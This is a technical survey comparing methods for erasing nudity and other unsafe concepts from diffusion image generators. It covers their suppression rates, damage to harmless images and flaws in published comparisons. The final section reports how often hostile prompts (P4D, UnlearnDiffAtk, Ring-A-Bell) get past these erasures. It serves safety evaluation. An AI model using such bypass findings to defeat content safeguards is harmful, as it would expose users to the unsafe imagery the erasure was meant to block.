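Zhou and colleagues ran EraseAnything and UCE on two flow-based generators. They measured FID against the base model's own images, so their scores aren't comparable with the FIDs above. Each of the two body-part columns is the sum of its category counts.

| Model | Images with nudity | All detected parts | Buttocks, female breasts and genitalia | CLIP score | FID |
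|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux, unaltered | 460 | 857 | 230 | 26.75 | – |
| Flux with EraseAnything | 126 | 178 | 43 | 25.94 | 30.62 |
| Flux with UCE | 162 | 230 | 58 | 26.09 | 26.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, unaltered | 351 | 565 | 77 | 25.30 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with EraseAnything | 40 | 49 | 14 | 24.52 | 41.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with UCE | 131 | 198 | 61 | 24.50 | 43.63 |

EraseAnything suppressed nudity better here than in its developers' own paper, *EraseAnything++*, leaving 21% of the detected parts on Flux compared with 33%. UCE left about the same share in both papers (27% and 29%). In *EraseAnything++*, EraseAnything preserved image quality much better than UCE, but here UCE stayed closer to the base model on Flux by both FID and CLIP score. EraseAnything's CLIP score fell by similar amounts in the two papers (0.8 and 0.6 points), so *EraseAnything++* seems to have measured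 its own method fairly but used an unusually destructive version of UCE.

The number of flagged images greatly understates the difference between the methods on Stable Diffusion 3. UCE reduced that number by almost two thirds, but it mostly removed detections of armpits, bellies, feet and male chests. Detections of female breasts only fell from 64 to 55. In the narrower count, UCE left 79% of the base model's detections and EraseAnything left 18%.

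*FlowErase-RL* reports a second independent test, on FLUX.1 Schnell, with much worse results for EraseAnything. EraseAnything left about 60% of the base model's nudity detections, compared with 70% for ESD and 33% for DVE. It also raised FID from 21.98 to 23.23. The baselines ran with the default settings from their public code, and EraseAnything's defaults were chosen for Flux.1 [dev].

The same paper's object test suggests that those defaults failed on Schnell. After EraseAnything was used to remove an object, that object still appeared in 79.0% of the relevant images, while the objects it should have kept appeared in 71.7%. A working erasure method can't produce that pattern, so the 60% figure is better evidence about one set of hyperparameters than about EraseAnything in general.

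### SLD, UCE and SalUn on Stable Diffusion

Zhou and colleagues compare the three older methods most directly, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts. Their table also includes an ordinary negative prompt.

| Method | Images with nudity | Buttocks, female breasts and genitalia | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 406 | 355 | 27.43 | – | – |
| SLD | 298 | 225 | 25.93 | 17.35 | 52.42 |
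| Negative prompt | 64 | 18 | 26.03 | 19.56 | 41.14 |
| UCE | 56 | 16 | 25.92 | 17.57 | 46.76 |
| SalUn | 5 | 0 | 23.29 | 48.00 | 63.57 |

SalUn suppresses by far the most nudity, but it also changes harmless pictures by far the most. UCE is clearly better than SLD because it leaves less than a fifth as many images with nudity, with almost the same FID and CLIP score.

The SLD result is suspiciously weak, though. SLD left 73% of the base model's flagged images, while a negative prompt left 16%. In SLD's original test, only the Weak setting left around three quarters of the inappropriate images. The table lists "SLD" without a setting. If it was Weak, UCE beat a version of SLD designed to intervene as little as possible.

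#### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

Moon and colleagues built the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB) partly because they considered I2P a poor test of unsafe content. According to figures they cite, NudeNet gives only 2.8% of I2P's images a nudity probability above 50%, and Q16 flags only 37.2% as inappropriate. HUB covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon or game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). It measures erasure, image quality, how well images match the prompt, damage to related concepts, performance on prompts in other languages, resistance to attack, and the computing resources used.

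A language model wrote the prompts in two stages. It first listed attributes of each concept, such as "War", "Murder" and "Bloodshed" for violence. It then wrote about 10,000 prompts per concept, each combining up to three attributes. One prompt describes people fleeing a bombed city, and another describes a stranger's hand closing around a woman's neck. Both describe violent scenes in detail without using the word "violence".

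The tests use Stable Diffusion 1.5, and each method has to suppress all three kinds of unsafe content at once. SLD runs at its Medium setting with its standard list of terms, and UCE maps the unwanted terms to the empty prompt. SalUn is not among the seven methods tested. The row labelled "SA", which is easy to mistake for SalUn, is Selective Amnesia, a different fine-tuning method.

| Test on unsafe content | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SLD Medium | UCE | ESD |
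|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUB prompts, flagged by Q16 | 64.7% | 33.9% | 60.3% | 34.3% |
| I2P prompts, flagged | 33.9% | 16.0% | 35.6% | 18.9% |
| HUB prompts in five other languages, flagged | 32.2% | 8.0% | 24.8% | 15.9% |
| FID on COCO | 13.20 | 17.84 | 13.95 | 15.73 |

SLD roughly halved the share of unsafe images, while UCE barely changed it and did worst of the seven methods. This may be because UCE relies on names, and these prompts can describe unsafe scenes without the words it redirects. SLD depends less on the user's wording, which may also explain its strong results on prompts translated into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese.

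UCE did much better on named concepts. The share of pictures showing an erased celebrity fell from 62.8% to 0.1%, and the share showing an erased character fell from 68.3% to 3.4%. These results, together with its high image quality, gave UCE the best average rank in the whole benchmark. A developer who picked a safety method by overall rank would therefore choose UCE, even though it did worst on unsafe content.

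HUB isn't a good test of nudity on its own because Q16 detects it poorly. The averages probably depend mostly on violence and disturbing images, so UCE's failure here is compatible with its much better nudity results under NudeNet.

#### The SLD row in OrthoEraser

*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also compared UCE and SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using I2P prompts and NudeNet. NudeNet detected 646 body parts for the base model, 186 for UCE and 212 for SLD Medium. SLD's counts by category look doubtful, though the totals seem reasonable. According to the table, SLD more than tripled detections of female genitalia, from 21 to 72, and doubled those of male genitalia.

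*OrthoEraser* lists the copied SLD numbers under the wrong headings. Its SLD row has the same eight numbers, in the same order, as the SLD Medium row in MACE's comparison, but MACE's columns begin with armpits and belly, whereas *OrthoEraser*'s begin with female breasts and female genitalia.

| Body part | Base model in *OrthoEraser* | SLD as printed | SLD under MACE's headings |
|---|---|---|---|
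| Female breasts | 183 | 47 | 39 |
| Female genitalia | 21 | 72 | 1 |
| Male breasts | 46 | 3 | 26 |
| Male genitalia | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Buttocks | 44 | 39 | 3 |
| Feet | 42 | 1 | 21 |
| Belly | 171 | 26 | 72 |
| Armpits | 129 | 3 | 47 |

The recount reveals the error, but checking the sum doesn't, because the total is 212 under either set of headings. For buttocks, female breasts and genitalia, the printed row gives SLD 179 detections against UCE's 56, which would make SLD far worse than UCE. With the headings corrected, SLD has 46 and does slightly better. Shi and colleagues follow the evaluation of an earlier method, SNCE, so the mix-up may have started before them.

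Even with the headings corrected, the row isn't fully comparable, because the baselines differ. Unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 had 743 detections in MACE and 646 in *OrthoEraser*. Measured against the MACE baseline, SLD left 29% of detections, the same share that UCE left in *OrthoEraser*.

#### Results for other kinds of harm

Kil and colleagues tested all seven I2P categories on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the 60 prompts in each category that Q16 rated most toxic. A vision-language model judged the images. The safe rate below is the share of images judged safe or only partly unsafe, and images unrelated to the prompt count as failures.

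| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | UCE | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 68.3% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Violence | 36.7% | 36.7% | 68.3% |
| Self-harm | 43.3% | 43.3% | 5.0% |
| Shocking | 15.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Illegal activity | 31.7% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| Harassment | 25.0% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| Hate | 25.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% |

With 60 prompts, one image changes a rate by 1.7 points, so most of the differences for UCE are noise. SLD Max clearly helped with sexual content and violence. Its rate for self-harm was only 5%, which is surprising because the weaker Strong setting removed most inappropriate images in that category in SLD's original test. Scoring may explain part of the gap, since irrelevant images count as failures here, unlike in the original test.

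An average over the seven categories would hide these differences. SLD Max averages 39.5%, only 4.5 points above the unaltered model, although it nearly doubled the safe rate for violence and almost eliminated safe, relevant pictures for self-harm.

### Why the tables disagree

UCE's results vary so much that they could support almost any conclusion. The table below shows how much unsafe content remained, as a share of the unaltered model's result in the same test. For SLD in *OrthoEraser*, the share is relative to the base model's result in MACE's comparison.

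| Comparison on Stable Diffusion | What counts as unsafe | SLD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Images with nudity, I2P | 73% | 14% |
| Shi and colleagues | Exposed body parts, I2P | 29% | 29% |
| Moon and colleagues | Images flagged by Q16, I2P | 47% | 105% |
| Moon and colleagues | Images flagged by Q16, HUB prompts | 52% | 93% |

Different detectors and prompts explain part of the spread, but not the results for violence. Zhou and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both used Q16 to check images generated from I2P's violence prompts, and their unaltered models had similar rates (38.2% and 40.1%). UCE lowered the rate to 8.9% in the first paper and 23.3% in the second. The most likely cause is that the two teams erased different words or mapped them to different targets.

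#### Copied numbers

Reusing a published result saves computing time and is harmless if the new experiment matches the old one exactly. But as the cases above show, baselines from Stable Diffusion can end up beside methods tested on Flux, and a row can be copied under the wrong headings. Smaller mismatches, such as a different sampler or different seeds, may not be visible, but readers can check for them by comparing the unaltered model's results in the two papers. If those results differ, as 743 and 646 do, the borrowed row comes from an experiment that doesn't match the new one.

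#### Untuned baselines

Researchers usually tune their own method and run the others with default settings, which may suit a different model, as with EraseAnything on Schnell, or a different task. Kil and colleagues report that UCE's safe rate on sexual prompts was 60.0% when it erased only sexual content, but 80.0% when it used a longer list of words to erase all seven kinds of harm together. A researcher who tested only the single-concept version would have underestimated UCE as a baseline against nudity.

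*EraseAnything++* reports a single result for each of the older methods: 173 detected parts for UCE, 199 for EraseAnything and 208 for SalUn. The new method's count ranges from 160 to 236 when only its tolerance $\varepsilon$ changes, so it could rank first or last among the four depending on that setting.

#### One strength per method

Every method can suppress more unsafe content if the operator accepts more change to harmless images, so a single result per method mostly reflects how strong a setting the researchers chose. Kil and colleagues avoid this problem for SLD by testing all four presets. The results below are for 142 nudity prompts from UnlearnDiff, the mildest of their four test sets. FID measures how far each method's images for COCO captions are from the base model's.

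| Method | Safe or partly safe | Fully unsafe | Unrelated to the prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 64.1% | 33.1% | 2.8% | – |
| SLD Weak | 66.2% | 31.0% | 2.8% | 11.09 |
| SLD Medium | 78.9% | 16.9% | 4.2% | 12.26 |
| SLD Strong | 87.3% | 8.5% | 4.2% | 14.56 |
| SLD Max | 87.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 18.46 |
| UCE | 82.4% | 16.2% | 1.4% | 11.45 |

UCE scores 16 points higher than SLD Weak but five points lower than SLD Strong, so a paper that included only one SLD setting could show either method ahead. It is more useful to compare how much each method suppresses for the same change to harmless images. UCE's FID of 11.45 lies between those of SLD Weak and Medium. Interpolating linearly between those settings puts SLD at about 70% safe at the same FID. UCE reached 82%, so it was the better choice at that level of change. An operator who wants more suppression needs a stronger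 SLD setting or a stronger version of UCE, which the table doesn't include.

Max is also a poor choice of preset on these prompts. Moving from Strong to Max produced no additional safe images, but it turned some unsafe pictures into irrelevant ones and raised FID by almost four points.

#### Testing one's own method

In each of these papers, the researchers who developed the new method also ran the tests, and their method usually performs best. This can happen without any dishonesty, because researchers know their own method best, choose the measures, and tend to stop tuning when the results look good.

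Sometimes the measure also favours the new method directly. *FlowErase-RL* trains the generator with a reward that includes the CLIP match between image and prompt, then uses CLIP score to judge how well the generator still follows prompts. The trained generator scores 32.57, compared with 31.33 for the unaltered model. Training for a high CLIP score should raise it, so this result needs support from a measure not used in training.

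Comparisons between baselines in someone else's paper avoid this bias. For example, Zhou and colleagues had no stake in whether EraseAnything beat UCE, so their comparison of the two is more credible than the one in the EraseAnything paper. However, they tested only one configuration of each method.

### How to run a fair comparison

1. **Use one base model.** Every method should start from the same weights and use the same sampler, number of steps, guidance scale, prompts and seeds. Run the unaltered model under these conditions too. SLD changes the guidance sum, but everything else in its sampler should stay the same.

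2. **Rerun every baseline.** Published numbers are useful for checking the new run, but they shouldn't appear as results in the new table. For a method moved to another architecture, name the layers it changes. On Flux, an operator can test a steering method such as DVE in SLD's place, but the table must not call it SLD.

3. **Tune all the methods equally.** Give each one the same number of trial settings, and choose among them with prompts outside the test set. For UCE the trials should include different lists of words and replacement texts. For SalUn they should include the share of frozen weights and the length of training. EraseAnything needs trials of the erasure strength $\eta$ and the learning rates.

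4. **Test a range of strengths.** Plot unsafe content against the change to harmless images, with a curve for each method, and compare the methods at equal levels of change. SLD already has four presets. UCE can vary the weight of its erasure term, and EraseAnything can vary $\eta$. For SalUn, saving the model at several points during training gives a curve without extra runs.

5. **Report each category.** For nudity, give the count for every body part and the number of flagged images. Keep violence, self-harm and the other harms separate, and report how many pictures no longer match the prompt.

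6. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Draw new sets of prompts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference between two methods each time. If the sign of the difference often changes, the test hasn't separated them.

Generating harmless images takes the most computation. Testing four methods at five strengths each requires about 94,000 images for the I2P prompts, but 600,000 for the usual 30,000 COCO captions. With a pairwise measure such as LPIPS, a smaller set of captions is enough to draw the curves, and the full set is needed only for the few settings in the final table.

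## When removal damages other images

A test on everyday captions can miss serious damage, however many images it uses. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested models that had unlearned nudity, including one altered with AdvUnlearn, a 2024 fine-tuning method that trains against hostile prompts. AdvUnlearn barely changed Stable Diffusion 1.4's FID on COCO captions, from 17.87 to 18.48. But on a benchmark whose prompts specify colours, counts and positions, the average score fell by 37%.

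### What an average FID misses

FID compares whole collections of images, so it dilutes damage that affects a few of them. Suppose the reference is the base model's own output, and a removal method shifts the Inception features of a fraction $p$ of the images by a vector $\delta$. The two means differ by $p\delta$, so the first term of the FID is $p^2\|\delta\|^2$. If 2% of the images are affected, this term is 0.04% of what it would be if every image had changed as much. For small $p$, the covariance term shrinks in roughly the same way.

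FID measured against real photographs can improve even when the model loses the ability to draw a common subject. In *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked whether models that had unlearned nudity could still draw a person. They generated images from prompts containing "person" and counted how often CLIP matched the image to that word rather than to any of 80 object names.

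| Method | FID on COCO | "Person" recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.12 | 97% |
| ESD | 13.75 | 89% |
| UCE | 14.31 | 83% |
| AGE | 11.25 | 79% |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.53 | 36% |
| STEREO | 17.83 | 11% |

AGE, another fine-tuning method, has the best FID in the table, but CLIP detected no person in a fifth of its images. STEREO, which also trains against attacks, still generated people, but Kim and colleagues found them so degraded that they were barely recognisable, which explains STEREO's very low score.

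The smaller differences are uncertain. The scores agreed well with human counts (a correlation of 0.905), but they depend on the network that does the matching. When SigLIP, a similar network, replaces CLIP, AdvUnlearn scores 80% and the unaltered model 47%, which contradicts Kim and colleagues' statement that the ranking holds. They also list UCE's CLIP result as 83% in one table and 91% in another. The example images show AdvUnlearn failing to draw people, but UCE's loss could be small.

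Clothed people are common in COCO, but FID doesn't measure whether a person appears where the caption asks for one. Swimwear is rarer, and medical illustrations, nude sculpture and oil paintings hardly appear, because COCO consists of everyday photographs. These subjects are among the most likely to be damaged when a developer removes nudity. A model that stops drawing swimsuits can even score better on the usual suppression test, a NudeNet count, if the count includes bellies, armpits and feet. Nobody seems to have published scores for swimwear or medical images with any of the four methods, so a developer who needs those scores has to measure them.

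Komaei Koma and colleagues took the top 200 I2P prompts for nudity and had ChatGPT rewrite each one without it, so that "a naked man" became "a man". A question-answering model then scored how well the images matched the rewritten prompts. The score fell by 1.8% for UCE, 9.2% for ESD and 74.4% for SalUn. A developer could test for similar damage by writing prompt pairs for swimwear, anatomy and art, then running the original and edited models on them with the same seeds.

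### Attributes, counts and positions

The main part of the same study measured composition, which is whether a model can combine the right objects, colours and numbers in one picture. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested 16 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including UCE and SalUn but not SLD. They used two benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, and excluded prompts that mentioned the removed concept. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

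| Test | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | UCE | ESD | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench++, colours | 0.357 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.121 |
| T2I-CompBench++, textures | 0.397 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.121 |
| T2I-CompBench++, counts | 0.449 | 0.430 | 0.405 | 0.220 |
| T2I-CompBench++, positions in the picture | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.028 |
| T2I-CompBench++, mean of eight categories | 0.321 | 0.324 | 0.287 | 0.166 |
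| GenEval, one object | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.328 |
| GenEval, two objects | 0.351 | 0.268 | 0.240 | 0.035 |
| GenEval, mean of five categories | 0.459 | 0.440 | 0.408 | 0.137 |

SalUn removed nudity from all 200 I2P images, compared with 93.5% for UCE. But when given GenEval prompts for a single object, SalUn failed to draw the object about two thirds of the time. Many of its images were just repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, in which NudeNet detects no nudity.

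UCE caused a smaller loss that its averages don't show. The share of pictures that correctly showed two requested objects fell from 35.1% to 26.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 396 images, which would mean 33 fewer pictures showed both objects, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

UCE's reported 38.5% fall on GenEval's position test is weak evidence of damage. The scores are consistent with 13 correct images out of 400 for the base model and 8 for UCE. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already so bad at placing objects that this test can hardly detect further damage. Measured damage can also depend heavily on the benchmark. AdvUnlearn lost 37% on T2I-CompBench++ but only 10% on GenEval.

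### SalUn: harmless for churches, harmful for nudity

The original SalUn paper reports an average FID of 1.22 after removing Imagenette objects, but no image-quality score after removing nudity. Later papers report COCO scores for both object and nudity removal. The most useful is *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn and tested SalUn on removing nudity and churches with the same 10,000-caption procedure.

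| Source | Removed concept | FID, base model | FID, SalUn | CLIP score, base model | CLIP score, SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn paper | Nudity | 16.70 | 33.62 | 0.311 | 0.287 |
| Komaei Koma and colleagues | Nudity | 17.87 | 22.97 | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn paper | Church | 16.70 | 17.38 | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| Kim and colleagues | Tench | 14.12 | 14.05 | 0.314 | 0.315 |

UCE's FID after removing nudity was only 17.10 in the AdvUnlearn paper, so the captions and detector settings can't explain SalUn's 33.62. *Forget Vectors at Play* (2024) also found that SalUn suppressed more nudity than the paper's own method but lowered the CLIP score much more.

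The Imagenette figure can differ from these for three reasons. It comes from removing objects instead of nudity, and it covers only the nine remaining classes, whereas COCO captions describe all kinds of scenes. Fan and colleagues also define the remain set as everything outside the forget set, so the remain term trains the model on those same nine classes. A low FID on Imagenette therefore mostly shows that SalUn preserved classes the model had just been trained on.

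The choice of test explains only part of the damage. When SalUn removed churches, it raised the FID by less than a point on COCO captions too. Most of the damage must therefore come from the nudity recipe, and the most likely reason is its narrow remain set, which contains only clothed people from a single prompt.

EraseDiff, a related fine-tuning method, shows the same pattern. In the AdvUnlearn paper, its FID was 17.46 after removing churches and above 100 after removing nudity. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured 73.11 for nudity. EraseDiff's own paper reported 19.55 for nudity, using almost the same replacement prompt as SalUn. Other teams evidently couldn't reproduce that result, so it doesn't rule out the replacement prompt as a cause of SalUn's damage.

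Nobody has isolated the effect of the remain set by training SalUn twice with only that set changed. Nudity is also a broader concept than churches, and removing it may require larger changes.

Prompt wording may also matter. SalUn's forget and remain prompts and GenEval's prompts all begin with "a photo of", while COCO captions are usually fuller descriptions. If training partly tied that phrase to people, it would help explain why SalUn failed most one-object prompts while its COCO FID rose by only five points. Asking for the same objects in longer sentences would test this.

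### UCE: similar concepts and missing names

UCE begins to lose general quality at around 100 erased artists, but far fewer edits can damage images of concepts similar to the erased ones. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026) used UCE to remove look-alike ImageNet classes from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Recognition of German shepherds fell from 78.3% to 3.3%, of pugs from 90.0% to 6.7% and of Persian cats from 85.0% to 3.3%. The paper's own method removed golden retrievers and tiger cats but kept recognition of these three breeds between 76% and 84%, so they were evidently not removal targets. UCE's CLIP score on COCO captions also fell, from 31.43 to 28.04.

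This kind of damage follows from UCE's formula, because each edit also changes the model's output for words whose text vectors correlate with the edited word's. The vectors for "German shepherd" and "golden retriever" are probably close, and the effects of several similar edits can add up. The remedy is to add neighbouring breeds to the preservation set. The operator then has to test breeds that are not in the set, because the listed ones are the easiest to protect.

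Removal can also damage images of things that share visual features with the removed concept but belong to a different category. After removing the yellow cartoon character Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Moon and colleagues asked each model for ten photos of a banana. The unaltered model drew a banana in eight of the ten images, UCE in six, SLD in five and ESD in two. ESD's loss is convincing, but UCE's loss of two images is too small to show harm.

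### SLD: no warm-up and too much momentum

SLD's Max setting has no warm-up and a threshold that is effectively off, so it tends to give a picture a different layout from the base model's, even with the same seed. LPIPS on shared seeds will detect this, but FID may not. Because Max changes the warm-up, the threshold and the scale together, its published results don't show which of them causes the damage. Running Max with Strong's seven warm-up steps would separate the effect of the warm-up from that of the other two.

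Milder settings do little harm to related content. For each concept, Moon and colleagues picked the 100 dictionary words closest to it, as measured by CLIP, and generated ten images per word. After removing unsafe content, SLD Medium produced the requested thing in 54.1% of images, compared with 60.9% for the base model and 57.1% for UCE. The figure for ESD was only 12.4%, although its FID on COCO was better than SLD's. Some of the words closest to "nudity" may themselves be unsafe, so part of ESD's loss could be intended.

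Extreme settings visibly degrade the images, sometimes without lowering the CLIP score. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ported SLD to Flux.1 [dev] in *Differential Vector Erasure*, the paper that introduced DVE. SLD's Max setting reduced the number of detected body parts from the base model's 605 to 362, so they searched for stronger settings. One of these cut the count to 218 and raised the CLIP score from 30.85 to 31.83, but the pictures were blurry and full of artifacts.

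SLD's momentum formula suggests why. That setting used no warm-up, a momentum scale of 1.0 and a decay of 0.8. With a constant push $g$, the correction at step $n$, counting from zero, is

$$\gamma_n = g\,\big[1+(1-0.8)\,n\big].$$

It reaches $6.4g$ by the last of 28 steps, but stays below $2g$ at the recommended maximum scale of 0.5. The paper also reprints SLD's weight formula with the mistaken maximum. If the port used that version, its weights would have no upper limit, which would be another cause of the artifacts.

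A second setting used a decay of 1.2 and left 512 body parts, more than the Max setting did. Zhang and colleagues blame its high threshold, but the momentum is a more likely cause. With a decay of 1.2, the bracket becomes $1-0.2n$, which is negative from the seventh step, so SLD would begin to steer *towards* the unsafe concept.

### EraseAnything: three objects at once

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well EraseAnything removes several objects from Flux.1 [dev]. They chose 12 ImageNet objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a goose, and grouped them into 12 overlapping sets of three. After removing each set, they generated 20 images per object and classified them with ResNet-50.

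| Model | Erased objects still recognised | Other objects recognised | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 [dev] | 88.3% | 88.3% | 30.85 | 115.27 |
| EraseAnything, one object | 28.8% | 82.8% | 30.56 | 115.70 |
| EraseAnything, three objects | 23.1% | 55.6% | 29.32 | 116.51 |
| ESD, three objects | 23.9% | 67.2% | 30.46 | 115.15 |
| DVE, three objects | 3.5% | 71.7% | 29.33 | 106.94 |

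When EraseAnything erased three objects instead of one, its score on the objects it should have kept fell by 27 percentage points, while its FID rose by less than a point. All the FIDs are very high because the test used only 480 captions. EraseAnything's CLIP score fell by 1.2 points, but DVE's fell by as much, even though DVE kept many more objects.

Removing parachute, banana and Siamese cat did the most damage. The unaltered model drew the nine other objects recognisably in 85% of images, compared with 78% for DVE, 47% for ESD and 22% for EraseAnything. With 180 images, these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

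Interference between the removals is a more plausible explanation than similarity between the concepts, since a parachute has little in common with a chain saw or a French horn. If a developer trains one adapter per object and adds them together, the protective losses are never applied to the combined model. If a single adapter handles all three objects, its few trainable parameters have to account for every removal. Testing each adapter alone and then in combination would show whether the damage appears before they are combined.

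The test comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, and EraseAnything may not have been well tuned. EraseAnything often failed even when it had only one object to remove. After it was used to remove churches, the classifier recognised them in 80% of images, up from 70% before. The experiment is good evidence that combining removals is risky, but a better-tuned EraseAnything might do less damage.

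### Symptoms and checks

| Method | Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | Same seed, different layout | No warm-up, threshold effectively off | LPIPS against the base model; repeat with seven warm-up steps |
| SLD | Blur and artifacts with a normal CLIP score | Momentum scale above 0.5 | Look at the images; lower the scale |
| UCE | Related breeds or styles disappear | Similar edits, short preservation set | Prompts for relatives that are not on the list |
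| UCE | Captions ignored in general | Hundreds of edits | CLIP score on COCO captions |
| SalUn | Brick walls or other repetitive backgrounds | Narrow remain set | One-object prompts; retrain with varied captions |
| EraseAnything | Unrelated objects disappear | Several removals combined | Object recognition for each adapter alone, then together |

### Does removal have to damage related concepts?

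Wang and colleagues argued in September 2026 that some damage is unavoidable because related concepts overlap inside the model. To measure this overlap for horses, they recorded the average output of one cross-attention layer halfway through denoising for each of many prompts that produce a horse. These points form the horse's region, and the horse's entanglement $\kappa$ is the fraction of the region's volume that other concepts also occupy. Their estimates of $\kappa$ range from 0.27 for castles to 0.89 for dogs.

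Their theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that moving an activation by one unit changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most $L$. The second is that erasure moves every activation in the concept's region by some minimum distance. If the altered model draws the concept with probability at most $\varepsilon$ for any prompt, that distance must be at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Because a share $\kappa$ of the region also belongs to other concepts, their activations must move too, by an average of

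$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

Perfect erasure ($\varepsilon=0$) with no disturbance ($\gamma=0$) is therefore impossible whenever $\kappa$ is above zero.

The experiments fit this trade-off. The table shows averages over five erased objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two right-hand columns are relative to the unaltered model.

| Method | Target absent when named | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
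|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| SLD Max | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

None of the thirteen methods removed more than 90% of the target while keeping more than 80% of related concepts. On Flux, ESD kept 36% to 41% of related concepts but at least 95% of unrelated ones.

But some of the "related concepts" are examples of the target. The lists include puppies and labradors for dogs, grizzlies for bears, and foals and mares for horses. Once dogs are removed, a model should fail to draw a labrador, so the test counts some successful erasure as damage. This also affects the entanglement estimates. Mares alone give horses a value of 0.78, and adding all the other neighbours raises it only to 0.81. Castles, whose neighbours are palaces and fortresses, have by far the lowest value of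 the five.

The theorem also proves less than the paper's title, *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, suggests. It shows that activations for other concepts must move, but a donkey's activations can move without spoiling the picture of the donkey. The first assumption sets only an upper limit on the harm a given movement can do, so there may be none. The proof also needs a regularity assumption to infer the share of prompts affected from the shared volume. Most prompts for other concepts have nothing to do with horses, even if donkeys fill much of the horse's region.

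The measured overlap comes from one layer at one step, and it depends heavily on that choice. For castles, it is 0.27 at step 25 but 0.77 at step 10. The base model can draw a donkey and a horse as different animals, so it must represent them differently somewhere, and a more selective edit might use that difference.

Tests on five additional targets only weakly supported Wang and colleagues' argument. As entanglement rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the share of related concepts preserved fell from 65.0% to 58.8%, averaged over four methods. In the main test, the choice of method changed that share by 70 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tested only objects, so applying their argument to nudity is an extrapolation.

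Papers that report little loss often measure content far from the target, so they don't refute the argument. With DVE, other objects scored 86.3%, against 88.3% for unaltered Flux, but those objects were mostly unrelated to the erased one. Kim and colleagues tested a closer concept, "person", with their method ReCARE, which trains the model to preserve words that often accompany the target. ReCARE removed nudity on ordinary prompts, and "person" scored 94%, compared with 97% for the base model, though it was the only related concept they scored when erasing nudity.

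The results for ACE, another erasure method in the composition study, are more informative because they cover content both close to nudity and far from it. ACE removed nudity from 99.5% of the test images and kept average composition scores at or slightly above the base model's. On the I2P prompts rewritten without nudity, its score fell by 14.7%. Damage seems to concentrate near the removed concept, as expected from the entanglement argument. But SalUn removed only half a percentage point more nudity than ACE, and its score on the same rewritten prompts fell by 74.4%, so most of SalUn's damage must be avoidable.

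## Whether the suppression holds under hostile prompts and further training

A model that produces few unsafe images on ordinary prompts may have lost the ability to draw the concept, or ordinary wording may just no longer trigger it. To distinguish the two, many comparisons include the attack success rate, which is the share of hostile prompts, meant to defeat the erasure, that still produce the removed content.

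Suppression that holds under ordinary prompts can fail under hostile ones. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) started from 142 I2P prompts for nudity and counted a failure whenever NudeNet detected a body part at a threshold of 0.45. ESD lowered the failure rate on these ordinary prompts from 92% to 14%, but it failed 75% of the time on P4D and 80% on UnlearnDiffAtk, two widely used tests with hostile prompts.

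Li, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *AEGIS*. They compared Stable Diffusion's noise predictions before and after ESD erased "nudity". The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed a lot, while those for three related words changed much less. ESD evidently altered the model's response to one word and its nearest synonym more than its response to the concept as a whole. The comparison covers only the noisiest step of generation, so it can't show how much of the concept survives in later steps.

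### Rates on Stable Diffusion

No recent paper on defences covers SLD, UCE and SalUn together, so the table combines *AEGIS*, *EGLOCE* (Ahn, Yoon and Baik, 2026) and *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). All three use NudeNet. *ActErase* starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the others from 1.4. Ring-A-Bell is a third hostile test, and *ActErase* runs three versions of it.

| Method | Paper | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
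|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | *AEGIS* | 93.6% | 79.6% | 33.1% |
| UCE | *ActErase* | 94.2% | 50.5% | 62.1% to 74.7% |
| SLD | *EGLOCE* | 92.0% | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| SalUn | *AEGIS* | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| ESD | *AEGIS* | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% |
| ESD | *EGLOCE* | 58.3% | 29.6% | 29.1% |
| ESD | *ActErase* | 62.4% | 27.2% | 50.0% to 66.7% |

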